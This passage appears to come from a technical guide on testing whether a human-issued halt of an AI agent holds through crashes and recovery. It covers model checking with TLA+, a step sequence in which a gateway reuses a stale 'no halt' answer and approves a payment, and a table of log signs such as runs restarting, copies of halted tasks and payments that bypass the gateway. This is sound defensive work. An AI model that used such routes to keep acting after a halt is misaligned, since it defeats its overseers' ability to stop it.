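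Repeated runs on one machine can also miss failures that depend on the order in which data is saved. *Stop Means Stop* describes a setting in which LangGraph could save a finished step's results and the next checkpoint in either order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step's outside effects and another didn't. Thousands of clean runs on the second machine wouldn't have revealed the problem, but forcing each order in turn would.

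Random runs are still useful because a test can force only an order of events that someone has thought of. Joshi runs each of the stops most likely to expose timing faults thirty times. One of his stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause.

### Checking every order in a model

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach. The description needs only the parts that affect a halt: the halt record, the checkpoint, the epoch numbers, the gateway's saved answer, and actions such as halt, acknowledge, crash, restore, pay and lift. *AgentRFC* (2026) explains that when TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, finds a state that breaks an invariant, it produces a minimal sequence of steps leading to that state.

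For a gateway that reuses its answers, the sequence might be:

1. The gateway reads the halt store and saves the answer "no halt".
2. The system stores the accountant's halt.
3. The screen acknowledges the halt.
4. The agent asks to pay invoice 15, and the gateway reuses its saved answer and allows the payment.

After the team delays the acknowledgment to allow for this, it can rerun the checker to see whether another order of steps still breaks the invariant. Khan modeled six recovery faults this way, and for each one the checker found a sequence of four to six steps that broke the invariant. An engineer might not think to test these sequences, even though they are short.

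*AgentRFC* replays each sequence from the checker against the real software as a forced-order test. It also checks each invariant separately, because TLC stops at the first violation it finds. As in the live tests, the team needs to check that a run can eventually continue after someone lifts its halt.

Writing a model takes effort, but software can now do some of it. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that generates TLA+ models from code. It found 62 bugs in a comparison where two simpler agents found 2 and 3. One of the simpler agents also raised a false alarm because it assumed that a protocol verified a certificate, which the protocol doesn't guarantee. A halt model could raise a similar false alarm if it required that no payment completes after the halt is acknowledged, when the system guarantees only that no payment starts after that point.

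A clean result covers only the formal model and the limited number of runs and halts in it. The real code may behave differently, so the team still needs the 20 cells. The checker also can't predict what a language model will decide. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), an architecture proposal, suggests applying formal methods to the fixed controls around a language model rather than to its reasoning. A halt is a good candidate because it should work whatever the language model decides.

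### Signs of failure in live logs

Some failures will appear only in live use. The most direct way to find them is to check the bank's statement against the halt records for payments that began during a halt. Other signs of failure can appear before any money moves.

| Sign in the logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A run changes from stopped to running, but nobody lifted its halt | A recovery path skipped the halt check |
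| The gateway keeps refusing calls from a halted run | The halt is working, but something keeps restarting the run |
| A new run appears with a halted task's identifier | A reset, fork or schedule started a copy |
| A recovered run makes a payment with no new read of the halt store | The gateway reused an old answer or didn't check |
| The bank's statement shows a payment missing from the gateway's log | The payment bypassed the gateway |
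| A halt disappears without a lift, or the minimum epoch falls | Someone restored an old halt store, or clean-up deleted the record |

The second sign matters even though no payment went out, because the gateway is then the only thing stopping the run. If the gateway fails or someone finds a way around it, a payment will follow.

An alarm for duplicate payments is not enough to test whether a halt survived recovery. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines agents whose code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. It estimates that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery. A rule that searched for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all the harm, which also included deleted data and orders for the wrong product. Such a rule would also miss a first payment of invoice 15 made after the halt.

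After a real halt, the team can also check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, as *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends. A pending task may not show up in the payment logs until it runs, possibly days later, so the team should repeat the check after each recovery until the halt is lifted.
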